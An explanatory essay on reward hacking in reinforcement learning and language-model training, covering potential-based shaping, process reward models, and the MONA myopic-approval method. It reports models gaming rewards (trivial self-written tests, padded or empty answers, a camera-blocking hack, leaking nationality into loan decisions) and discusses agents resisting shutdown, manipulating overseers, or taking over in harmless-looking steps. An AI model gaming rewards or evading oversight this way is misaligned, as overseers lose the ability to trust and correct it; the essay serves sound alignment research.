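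In a 2025 report, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning model R1. For mathematics and code, it used fixed rules to reward correct final answers and the required format. It tried process reward models but abandoned them because steps were hard to define and judge, and because using a learned model to judge them led to reward hacking. For general requests, it added learned reward models in a later stage of training, scoring helpfulness on the final summary alone and harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning. That division fits the argument about objectives, because a model can finish a helpful answer, while avoiding harm is a maintenance goal that one bad step can violate.

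OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish less about how they reward their newest models, so R1 is weak evidence of what they do now. Some systems combine step scores with a final check. The final check is worth keeping because, as Emadi points out, a chain of 100 steps that are each 99% likely to be right will be right throughout only 37% of the time. A trainer who only adds up step scores would give that chain 99 points out of 100 on average. Step scores can also be easier to hack than results if the trainer specifies them badly, and *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that they can make reasoning longer than the task needs.

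## When does rewarding steps make a finite task endless?

In two well-known experiments, a learning agent had a task with a definite end, a ride to a destination in one and a boat race in the other. In both, the agent got more reward by never finishing, because it was rewarded for things that normally happen on the way.

### A bicycle and a boat that went in circles

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained agent almost never reaches a distant goal by chance, so they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal. At first they set no penalty for riding away, so the agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal.

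Suppose a bicycle's goal is 100 metres away, and the reward is 10 for arriving and 1 for each metre towards the goal, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight there earns 110. Riding round a circle 20 metres across earns 20 per lap, because the bicycle gets 20 metres closer and then 20 metres further away. After six laps it has earned 120, and its return keeps growing for as long as the episode lasts, even though the designers wanted it to pursue an attainable goal.

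The boat comes from *CoastRunners*, a racing game in which OpenAI trained an agent in 2016. Most players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and those points were the agent's reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

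Both agents were simple by current standards, but a more capable agent would have had the same reason to circle. The bicycle agent could undo its progress and earn the same reward again, and the boat agent could hit the same targets again because they reappeared.

### A bonus that cancels out

Adding rewards to guide an agent's learning is called *shaping*. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do it without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its *potential*, such as minus the distance to the goal. On each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus:

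bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

Here γ is the discount factor. The bonuses cancel as follows:

1. Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. After discounting, the first bonus is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
2. The second bonus is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). Its last term cancels the first term of the bonus before it.
3. The same happens at every later step, so the bonuses add up to γ^TΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

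With no discount (γ = 1), an agent that returns to where it started earns a total bonus of zero. The bicycle would gain 20 on the way towards the goal and lose 20 on the way back.

With a discount, the bonuses from a single lap may not sum to exactly zero, but circling still gives no advantage. If the agent never stops, γ^T shrinks towards zero and the total bonus approaches −Φ(s₀), provided the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer sets the final state's potential to zero, and the total is again −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it started, so the bonus adds the same amount to every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any bonus without this form, there is some environment and ordinary reward for which the bonus changes the best policy.

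Leaving γ out of the formula is enough to reward an agent for going in circles. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent moves back and forth between a state with potential 0 and one with potential 10. Without γ in the formula, the bonus is 10 on the way there and −10 on the way back. The second bonus comes one step later, so it is discounted to −9, and the round trip yields a total of 1. With γ in the formula, the first bonus is 9 and the second is still discounted to −9, so the total is 0.

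If the final state keeps a potential of 8, an agent can earn 8 by stopping in a promising state without finishing the task.

This kind of shaping preserves the original objective, even a bad one. Adding it to the game's score would not have fixed the boat's behavior, because the score itself rewarded circling. OpenAI would have needed to reward finishing the race and use the boat's position on the course as the potential.

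### Sum, mean and minimum

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, often between 0 and 1, and trainers have to combine these scores. Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.95 and one bad step that scores 0.2. The table compares this solution with three other answers to the same problem.

| Answer | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sound steps and one bad one | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
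| The same, with fifteen filler steps at 0.95 | 18.25 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| Five sound steps at 0.95 | 4.75 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One sound opening step at 0.95, then nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When the step rewards are summed, the padded answer receives nearly four times as much reward as the sound solution. Adding more filler would increase the total further, so the reward is open-ended even though the mathematics problem is finite.

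The mean has an upper limit, but filler can still hide a mistake. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, give the size of the effect. If a solution has *k* steps with an average score of r, adding *m* steps with an average score of u changes the mean by

m/(k + m) × (u − r).

In the example, this is 15/20 × (0.95 − 0.80), or about 0.11. Each added filler step raises the mean toward 0.95, which it never reaches, so the reward is bounded but still open-ended, like n/(n + 1). A solution whose steps already average 0.95 gains nothing from the same filler, so the incentive to pad is strongest when the solution is flawed.

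Adding steps can never raise the minimum step score. In tests on one process reward model, Shihab and Afrin found 44 cases in which a padded wrong solution scored higher than the correct original under the mean, and only one under the minimum. For another model, the largest increase was 0.005 under either method, so the danger also depends on the scoring model. They caution that using the minimum does not solve the problem in general, because removing or rewriting the worst step can raise it, and a model may give wrong steps high scores.

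Another weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that the minimum and the mean are the same for a complete solution as for a sound opening sentence alone. Multiplying the scores is worse, since five steps at 0.95 give 0.77 and one step gives 0.95. Of these methods, only the sum rewards the model for continuing after a good first step, but it never gives the model a reason to stop.

### Giving credit for the worst step

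In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm must also assign credit to each step. Usually, a step's credit is the sum of all the scores from that step onwards, perhaps discounted. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that this sum is the main reason training on process reward models so often leads to reward hacking. In their method, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero.

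The difference is clearest in a solution that starts well and then goes wrong. The scores below are invented, but wrong steps score below zero, as in the experiments.

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Choose a method | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Plan the calculation | 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Make an error | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
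| Carry the error forward | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Under the sum, training makes the first two steps more likely and the attempted calculation less likely. A model can increase its reward by writing more preparation and leaving out the calculation, and Cheng and colleagues observed this behaviour. Under the minimum, training on the failed solution makes all the steps up to the error less likely.

In practice, a weighted sum that fits into ordinary training code approximates the minimum. Each score *r* gets a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), so low scores count for more, and a smaller *T* brings the result closer to the true minimum. For the solution with four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.20 when *T* is 0.1, and adding fifteen filler steps raises it only to 0.21. When *T* is 1, the same filler raises the sum from 0.69 to 0.87. If *T* is too large, filler therefore raises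 the score much as it does with the mean.

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, then used it to train three small language models. Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed almost at once. With the minimum, the models did about as well as models trained on checked final answers, and needed about 30% as many training steps. The best model, trained on step scores plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

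The minimum did not prevent all reward hacking. Some models learned to give answers with one step or none. The answer checker also sometimes passed long, highly repetitive responses, which could ruin a training run within five updates.

### Too many steps and too few

Other researchers have since seen models learn both to multiply steps and to avoid them, depending on how the reward used the scores. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on 17,000 mathematics problems, with sixteen attempts at each. A process reward model judged every step and then the whole solution. In one design, the reward was

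0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (1 if the whole solution was judged correct, otherwise 0).

The model learned to split simple operations, such as basic additions, into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. This design gave the lowest accuracy of the four the researchers compared.

The incentive to add steps was small. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%, which adds about 0.011 to the reward. But training used GRPO, so when every attempt gets the same verdict on the whole solution, even a difference of 0.011 can determine which attempts training favours, as the tiny penalty for extra words did earlier. The reward set no limit on the number of steps, but training cut off each response at 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), so the growth could not literally be endless.

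Another design gave the model credit for a step only when the judgement of that step agreed with the judgement of the whole solution. Without a penalty for extra steps, solutions grew even longer. The judge found few errors in long solutions, so the rule withheld very little credit.

A natural correction is to divide each step's reward by the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues tested such a design, with rewards before division of 1 for a correct step and −1 for a wrong one. If nine of ten steps are correct, the total is 0.8. The model learned to put its whole solution inside a single step. The judge usually approved the first part of that step, so the model received the full score of 1.

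Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward that used only the process reward model's final verdict on the solution. Its accuracy on three benchmarks was 41.1%, about the same as for the design that divided by the number of steps (41.2%) and lower than for the one that gave credit only where the two judgements agreed (44.0%). It averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on checked answers. But it needed strict rules about answer format. Without them, models learned to add an unrelated problem they could already solve, and the process reward model gave full marks for solving it.

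Scoring by the worst step produced shorter answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) used Cheng and colleagues' method to train Qwen2.5-7B with each of two process reward models. One had learned from human step labels, and the other from a language model's estimates of where solutions first go wrong. With the first, Qwen began giving empty or nearly empty answers after about 30 rounds. With the second, it learned after about 100 rounds to write one correct step and then stop. Asked to solve an equation containing an absolute value, it correctly set out the two cases but solved neither, and the answer scored 0.99.

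Two models that already specialised in mathematics completed training on the label-free scores without visible reward hacking, but both collapsed when trained on scores learned from human labels. To find out why, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another process reward model by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels produced by the label-free one. With this reward model, Qwen2.5-7B no longer gave empty answers and instead wrote complete solutions as one long step. The shortcut a model finds therefore seems to depend more on the pattern of labels than on the training method.

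Checking a tenth of the final answers did not reliably help in these experiments, and in one case the collapse came earlier with the checks than without. This conflicts with the more encouraging result in *Stop Summation*, which came from a similar setting, so developers can't assume that a few checked answers will make step scores safe.

In an even more extreme case, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026, *Reward Under Attack*) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, using only a process reward model's scores. When the reward was the lowest score given to any step, the model learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and nothing else. That sentence contains no mistake, so it earned a perfect reward, while accuracy fell to zero.

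They also tried a different process reward model, which estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and used its score for the last step as the reward. This time the answers were elaborate but wrong. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 during training, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

To see how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the answers to a separate set of problems rephrased without changing the mathematics.

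| Answers | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training added 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of it, or about 43%. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the scores of a larger model from the same family by only about 0.02 on average, so the rewording itself probably explains little of the drop. Accuracy hardly changed, so the other 57% of the gain must also have come largely from wrong answers rather than better reasoning. The experiment used one small language model on very hard problems, and the same model might have learned little from checked answers either. The 43% comes from one training run and may be quite different for other models.

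### Paying for a means as if it were an end

A designer who rewards a useful step can accidentally give the AI a reason to stay at that step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses this mistake by separating a state's *reward*, its worth in itself, from its *value*, which also counts the rewards it leads to. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant may wrongly conclude that she likes the taste. It would then cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

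The model has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an instrumental state, with a reward of −1. It can stay there indefinitely or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and leads back to the common state.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, and the agent spends 100 of them trying to leave the common state. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 per cycle, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best it can do. Its worst option is to stay in the instrumental state forever, earning −1 per step.

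Now suppose the designer gives the instrumental state a reward of 5 because it is useful. A full cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in that state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises this reward stays there and never reaches the goal again. Even a reward of 1, a hundredth of the goal's reward, would keep it there.

In the general version, the mistaken reward is (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value, up to rescaling or adding a constant. The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how far the designer has confused reward with value. The table applies this formula to the example, with values measured from the common state.

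| State | True reward | Value | Mistaken reward when β is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The instrumental state is almost as valuable as the goal because the agent has already done the hard part, which is leaving the common state. Mixing in 5% of its value makes staying there more rewarding than completing the cycle. In this example, anything above about 2% would be enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above zero, the agent gets the worst possible result if M is large enough and ε small enough.

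The proof covers only the three-state model, but the paper identifies two conditions that could cause the same problem elsewhere. High-reward states must be hard to visit often, and other states must be easy to revisit and have high value but little reward of their own. A designer can create the problem by shaping a reward by hand or by learning it from people's choices. If people compare single moves from the same position and choose the one with better prospects, a standard method with unlimited data learns the value instead of the reward.

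Van Roy's Stanford lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give an example from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play it, using a reward learned from people's choices between short clips of play. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, so the top of the ladder is a good place to be. The trained agent climbed the ladder and stayed at the top. Its chain of means ended at the ladder, so the problem was not Aristotle's regress.

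Van Roy describes a possible remedy that he and Marklund proposed in 2024. Their method assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards it contains plus the value of its final state, and learns reward and value separately. But people's choices may not fit that assumption exactly, and in the three-state model even a little remaining confusion can trap the agent.

The same problem arises when a model receives step rewards repeatedly for being in a promising position. Many automatic labels score a step by how often the model reaches the right answer from there, which is a value. Suppose a half-finished solution leads to the right answer 75% of the time. If the model restates what it already knows, its chance of success stays at 75%, and a reward that sums the scores grows by another 0.75. The model can do this many times but can give its final answer only once, so both conditions for the problem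 hold.

Valid steps can be part of what the user wants, as in a proof. But the user doesn't want as many of them as possible, so a reward for each step labeled valid still makes the number of steps a goal in itself.

Rewarding changes in value avoids both the ladder and the repeated restatements. In the three-state example, the instrumental state could have a potential of 5 and the others 0. With no discount, the agent would gain 5 on entering the instrumental state, lose 5 on leaving it and get no bonus for staying, so it would do best to complete the cycle. Likewise, a restatement that left the chance of success at 75% would earn nothing.

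This correction does not make the scores reliable. With no discount, the changes in a solution's score add up to its last score minus its first, and the first is the same for every attempt at a problem. Rewarding each change would therefore rank whole answers just as the last step's score does, and Tiwari and colleagues used that score in the run that produced elaborate wrong answers. Their model could not increase its reward through repetition alone, but it could still do so by looking close to success at the end. The rule from Ng and colleagues prevents this by setting the final potential to zero, so that only the ordinary reward, such as a check of the answer, distinguishes one attempt from another. If no one can check the answer, there may be no ordinary reward, and the trainer has to rely on the step scores.

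## Does judging each step in advance prevent reward hacking over many steps?

The bicycle in the previous section rode in circles because training added up its rewards over the whole ride. An agent trained that way has a reason to take any step that leads to more reward later, including one that makes its later work easier to pass off as good. In *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training each action only on the reward for that action. To keep the agent from being short-sighted, the reward includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, a team or another model.

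The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high return through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. For example, a coding assistant that writes its own tests could write trivial ones and then write bad code that passes them. Single-step reward hacking needs only one action, such as telling a user what they want to hear.

### The two objectives

Let r_i be the reward for action *i*, T the last step and γ the discount factor. MONA splits the reward for an action into an immediate part, r_i^I, and the overseer's approval, r_i^A.

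| Method | What training tries to maximise when the agent takes action *i* |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The expected value of r_i + γr_(i+1) + γ²r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)r_T |
| MONA | r_i^I + r_i^A |

Suppose the overseer of the coding assistant dislikes trivial tests and marks them down. The invented numbers below show what each method would favour.

| Tests the assistant writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Total under ordinary training | What MONA counts for the tests |
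|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Trivial | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.04 |

Ordinary training teaches the assistant to write trivial tests, even though the overseer scored that step correctly, because the extra reward for code that passes them outweighs the penalty for writing them. MONA still trains the assistant to write code that passes, but the reward for the code no longer affects how it writes the tests, so it learns to write thorough ones.

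MONA therefore differs from process supervision as most developers practise it. They score each step but usually still add up the scores, so an agent can learn a process that looks good at every step but sets up a hack.

### What the agent has a reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive on something if it could do better by its training objective by controlling that thing. Let s_i be the state that action *i* directly affects. The proof runs as follows:

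1. Draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. Action *i* affects s_i, each state affects the next state, and each state affects its own reward.
2. By an earlier result, the agent has a control incentive on something exactly when a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action's objective.
3. Ordinary training counts every later reward, so such chains run through every later state.
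4. MONA counts only the immediate reward and the approval for action *i*. The chains to these pass through s_i and go no further.

Ordinary training therefore gives the agent a control incentive on all the states from s_i to s_T and all their rewards, while MONA limits that incentive to s_i, r_i^I and r_i^A. Under MONA, the agent still has a reason to make the overseer think well of its current action, but not to arrange for higher approval later.

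MONA removes one of the main causes of endless accumulation. Suppose an agent runs a shop for 100 days and its reward is each day's profit. On the first day, it can spend 50 on a warehouse that adds 1 to the profit on each of the other 99 days. If later profits aren't discounted, ordinary training favours the purchase, which gains 49 overall. Under MONA, the purchase costs 50 and earns nothing unless the overseer approves of it. The same applies if the agent can spend money to make itself hard to switch off. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that rewarding outcomes over long periods strengthens the incentive to pursue such instrumental goals.

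However, MONA doesn't make the objective satiable. The agent still prefers more profit today to less, and an overseer who approves of whatever raises later profit will approve of the warehouse, then a second and a third. The limit on accumulation comes from the overseer's judgement about how much is enough.

MONA also changes what happens when a trainer rewards a useful position. In the three-state example from the previous section, an agent that collected part of a state's value at every step stayed in the instrumental state forever. Under MONA, the agent in that state gets an approval of 97.1 for staying and 99.0 for moving on to the goal, so it moves on. It can't gain by collecting the 97.1 repeatedly, because training never adds the approvals together. But the two approvals differ by only about 2 points, so an overseer with slightly inaccurate forecasts could still keep the agent there.

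Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy for the original task if forecasts are perfect. They also prove a more useful result for imperfect overseers. Suppose the approval for an action is the return an expert could expect to earn after it. If training works perfectly, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it chooses the action that would leave the expert in the best position. It can therefore outperform an agent that only imitates the expert.

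### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the two that used a language model, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards for the second step also affected the first.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a small Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned reward for the share of tests its code passed, with a small penalty for length. A fixed copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, and this score counted a tenth as much as the score for the code. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to improve it much. They trained it with ten random seeds for each method.

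With ordinary training, the model earned more reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. After about 500 training steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward but did better on the separate tests, and solved the same problem by calling Python's sorting function.

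The grader gave no credit for covering more of the problem, so MONA did not reward thorough tests either. It only removed the incentive to write tests that the model's later code could easily pass. The variety in the MONA model's tests probably came from Gemini's earlier training, and a model that started with worse habits might have kept those habits.

The second setting used invented loan applications and five seeds for each method. Gemini first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, and was penalized for mentioning it. It then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

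The MONA model scored close to this limit. The ordinarily trained model scored above it, and nationality continued to influence its decisions. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. The designers want it to push in one box, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. But the agent can use one box to block the camera, push in the other unseen and then push in the first. An intended solution of 6 moves would earn 0.94, while a hack of 20 moves would earn 1.80.

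This setting let the researchers vary how far ahead the agent optimised. They computed each agent's behaviour exactly instead of training a neural network, and based the approval on how well an agent with the intended behaviour would do from each state. An agent that looked one step ahead pushed in one box, while agents that looked further ahead blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking. Developers of a real system would find this harder, because they wouldn't know how many steps the hack takes.

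Farquhar and colleagues also trained small neural networks in this setting, with ten trials for each method, and found the same contrast. In another test, they started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior. The method can therefore remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

These results are good evidence that the mechanism works when the hack requires preparation. They are weaker evidence about ordinary tasks, because the researchers designed the settings to make hacking appear, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. The researchers also built an auction setting where two agents could collude, but left it out of the main results because even ordinary training never settled on collusion. A reader of the blog post asked for tests on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack. A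 team member agreed, but said that most of the team had moved on to other work.

### When approval depends on what happens next

An overseer could try to improve a forecast by simulating what follows. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan setting. After the agent rewrote an application, a model that training could not change made the loan decision. Approval of the rewrite then depended on whether that decision earned the reward. Training still covered only one step at a time, but the hacking returned, and nationality again influenced the decisions.

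The theorem's arrows help explain this. Once approval depends on the simulated decision, they lead from the agent's action, through that decision, to a reward that counts. This gives the agent a reason to influence the decision, even though the frozen model can't learn to cooperate with it.

Scoring every step is therefore not enough, even with a short horizon. The score must reflect how useful the step looks to the overseer and must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. This rules out some of the step labels that are easiest to produce, such as the scores and advantages that developers calculate by restarting the model from a step, because these depend on the outcome.

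Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to set approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer sets approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predict how useful the step is if the agent continues | Rejects good steps whose purpose the overseer can't see |
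| Ask a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will earn reward, and the overseer may approve without knowing why |
| Have the overseer finish the task, in a simulator or for real | The agent gains by nudging the overseer into completing a hack |
| Have the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Use the real final reward | Is the same as ordinary training |

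They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in the main language-model experiments. The overseer can still consider some consequences. In the discussion of the blog post, one commenter recommended showing the overseer of a computer-using assistant the immediate result of each click. If the assistant mistakenly opened a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page, the overseer could then approve of going back. The commenter considered this safe, and it would prevent many simple mistakes.

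A real overseer would probably rely on a model that has learned to predict approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began testing this by training two simple classifiers, one to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and the other whether it belonged to the hack. The approval score was the first prediction minus the second.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
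|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original experiment | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, original experiment | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original team released, so they don't independently confirm the team's result with neural networks. The third shows an agent that avoided the hack but usually failed at the task. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly used one seed for each design. As he points out, an agent that can hardly do anything has little chance to hack. Longer training might teach the agent to do the task or to exploit the classifiers.

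### What the overseer misses

MONA does nothing to prevent single-step hacks. In some coding runs, the model wrote a long list of special cases that returned the expected answer to each test. The length penalty discouraged this, but MONA itself did not. An overseer who misjudges steps, like the flawed reward models in the previous section, will still train the agent to produce bad ones.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to handle because one action gives the agent fewer ways to interfere with the evaluation and usually does less damage. Whether this holds depends on the size of the step. Writing one line of code and running a company for a month could both count as one step, so developers have to choose steps short enough for the overseer to judge, and these may have to be very short if the agent is very capable.

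The method also loses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, top players first took its Move 37 for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer scoring the move in advance would probably have given it low approval. Go has an exact measure of winning, so training on the result was safe. When the measure is flawed, a surprising move may be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

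How much this loss matters depends on the objective. A user who wants twelve tests to pass loses nothing if the assistant finds an ordinary solution instead of an ingenious one, but a trading firm that wants as much profit as possible loses something whenever the overseer rejects a better plan. The blog post expresses the hope that a coalition of people would support what it calls a "satisficing design", as long as they could still get what they wanted from AI. In the terms used here, the people who chose this training method would be satisficing, but the MONA agent would not, since it still looks for the action with the highest score.

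Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm, so developers should try better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who could not tolerate even rare, disguised failures and did not trust their monitor to catch them. They compared training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which can leave resistant bacteria behind.

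### Approval-directed agents

MONA develops an idea that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. He imagined an agent called Arthur that estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action after long thought. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes this as maximising V(*a*), the extent to which the human operator would consider action *a* good on reflection, rather than a utility function U.

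Christiano thought mistakes would do less damage in an *approval-directed* agent than in a goal-directed one. If the overseer, Hugh, is tired and rates actions carelessly, the agent, Arthur, will do careless work. But if designers give a goal-directed agent a slightly wrong goal, it may have a reason to hide the mistake and resist correction. However, Arthur can do no better than the less capable of the two, because he acts well only when he can predict Hugh's rating and Hugh can recognise a good action.

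The ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur can drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, or take a slow detour. He believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, the bridge has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur drives over the bridge. If Hugh instead rates driving onto a collapsing bridge at −1,000, the bridge's expected rating falls to about −9, and Arthur takes the detour.

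The MONA team learned of the idea partly through Christiano's writing and partly through Jonathan Uesato, who led the 2022 comparison of process and outcome feedback in mathematics. It also overlaps with Ought's case for supervising process. But Christiano described an agent that decides what to do by asking what its overseer would approve of. MONA is a training method, and a model trained on approval may not make decisions that way.

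### Can a model trained this way still plan?

Richard Ngo made this objection in 2020, before MONA existed. He argued that training an agent on one step at a time doesn't prevent it from thinking many steps ahead. If the overseer approves of chess moves that will lead to a win, the agent can earn more approval by working out which moves those are.

He supported this with an equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action *a* in state *s*, and let *s′* be the next state. Ordinary training favours the same actions if the reward is

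R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions *a′*. To see why, let Q(s, a) be the highest return an agent can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. If each action has a certain result, Q(s, a) = R + γ max Q(s′, a′). Putting M in place of Q and solving for R gives the formula. Each way of scoring single steps therefore has a counterpart that rewards long-term success, and planning could help an agent score well under either.

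Supporters of approval accept that training an agent on single steps need not make its thinking short-sighted. They argue that approval still has an advantage because a small error in a reward for outcomes can make seizing resources the best plan, whereas a small error in approval will rarely do so unless the overseer approves of the steps involved. Ngo replied that an overseer who wants an agent to collect berries, and approves of whatever leads to more berries, will also approve of acquiring the means to collect them. His opponents answered that a person would stop approving once the agent tried to take over the world. That is plausible if the overseer recognises the attempt, but a capable agent could divide it into steps that each look harmless.

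Ngo also argued that forecasting doesn't protect an overseer from manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict how the book will continue. If the prediction is detailed enough, it contains the propaganda, which may persuade the overseer to approve. If the prediction is too vague to include the propaganda, it may also be too vague to help the overseer judge plans that depend on small details, such as which bolts a rocket will need months later.

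Part of the disagreement was about how capable the overseer would be. Ngo thought it would need to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. His opponents hoped to achieve this by having AI systems help human overseers, for example by having two systems debate whether a step is good. The overseer could then be slow and use many resources, while the trained agent would be fast and use few. Readers of the MONA post suggested a similar use of debate.

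Farquhar and colleagues agree that Ngo's worry is reasonable and offer no guarantee. Even in theory, an agent that looks less far ahead doesn't always earn less reward. In one of their examples, an agent that optimises one step ahead earns 91, while one that optimises two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent could therefore also find a hack that takes many steps by luck. They think this is much less dangerous than training an agent to search for hacks.

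They are more concerned that a model might have goals of its own, reason about its situation and take a single action that commits its future selves to those goals. MONA's training doesn't reward this, but the kind of model that does well in training might also make such plans. The theorem about control incentives can't rule this out, because it describes what the training objective rewards, and a trained model may pursue something else.

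## Do trained models stop when the task is done?

A coding assistant that has made twelve tests pass normally reports back and waits for the next request. Current assistants rarely do anything like running the tests another thousand times, as the agent in Bostrom's paperclip story would. Some people conclude that today's models already satisfice and that there is no evidence for the worry about endless checking. Others reply that the models stop because they are too limited to keep track of long tasks, and that a more capable model with the same values might keep going.

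It is hard to decide between these views by watching a model stop, because models also stop when they give up. The most useful evidence would come from cases where a model has met its objective and could easily do more. But most experiments and incidents so far involve tasks the model had not finished.

### Routes to an open-ended goal

The simplest way for a model to get an open-ended goal is for someone to give it one. A user might ask a very capable assistant to do whatever would make her life go really well, which is a request it could never finish. Developers might also train a model on a task with no end point, such as keeping users engaged, or with a reward that accumulates without limit, like the boat's score in *CoastRunners*. Training text is another possible source, since it includes a great deal of writing about people and machines that want wealth or power, and a model playing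 such a character may act the same way.

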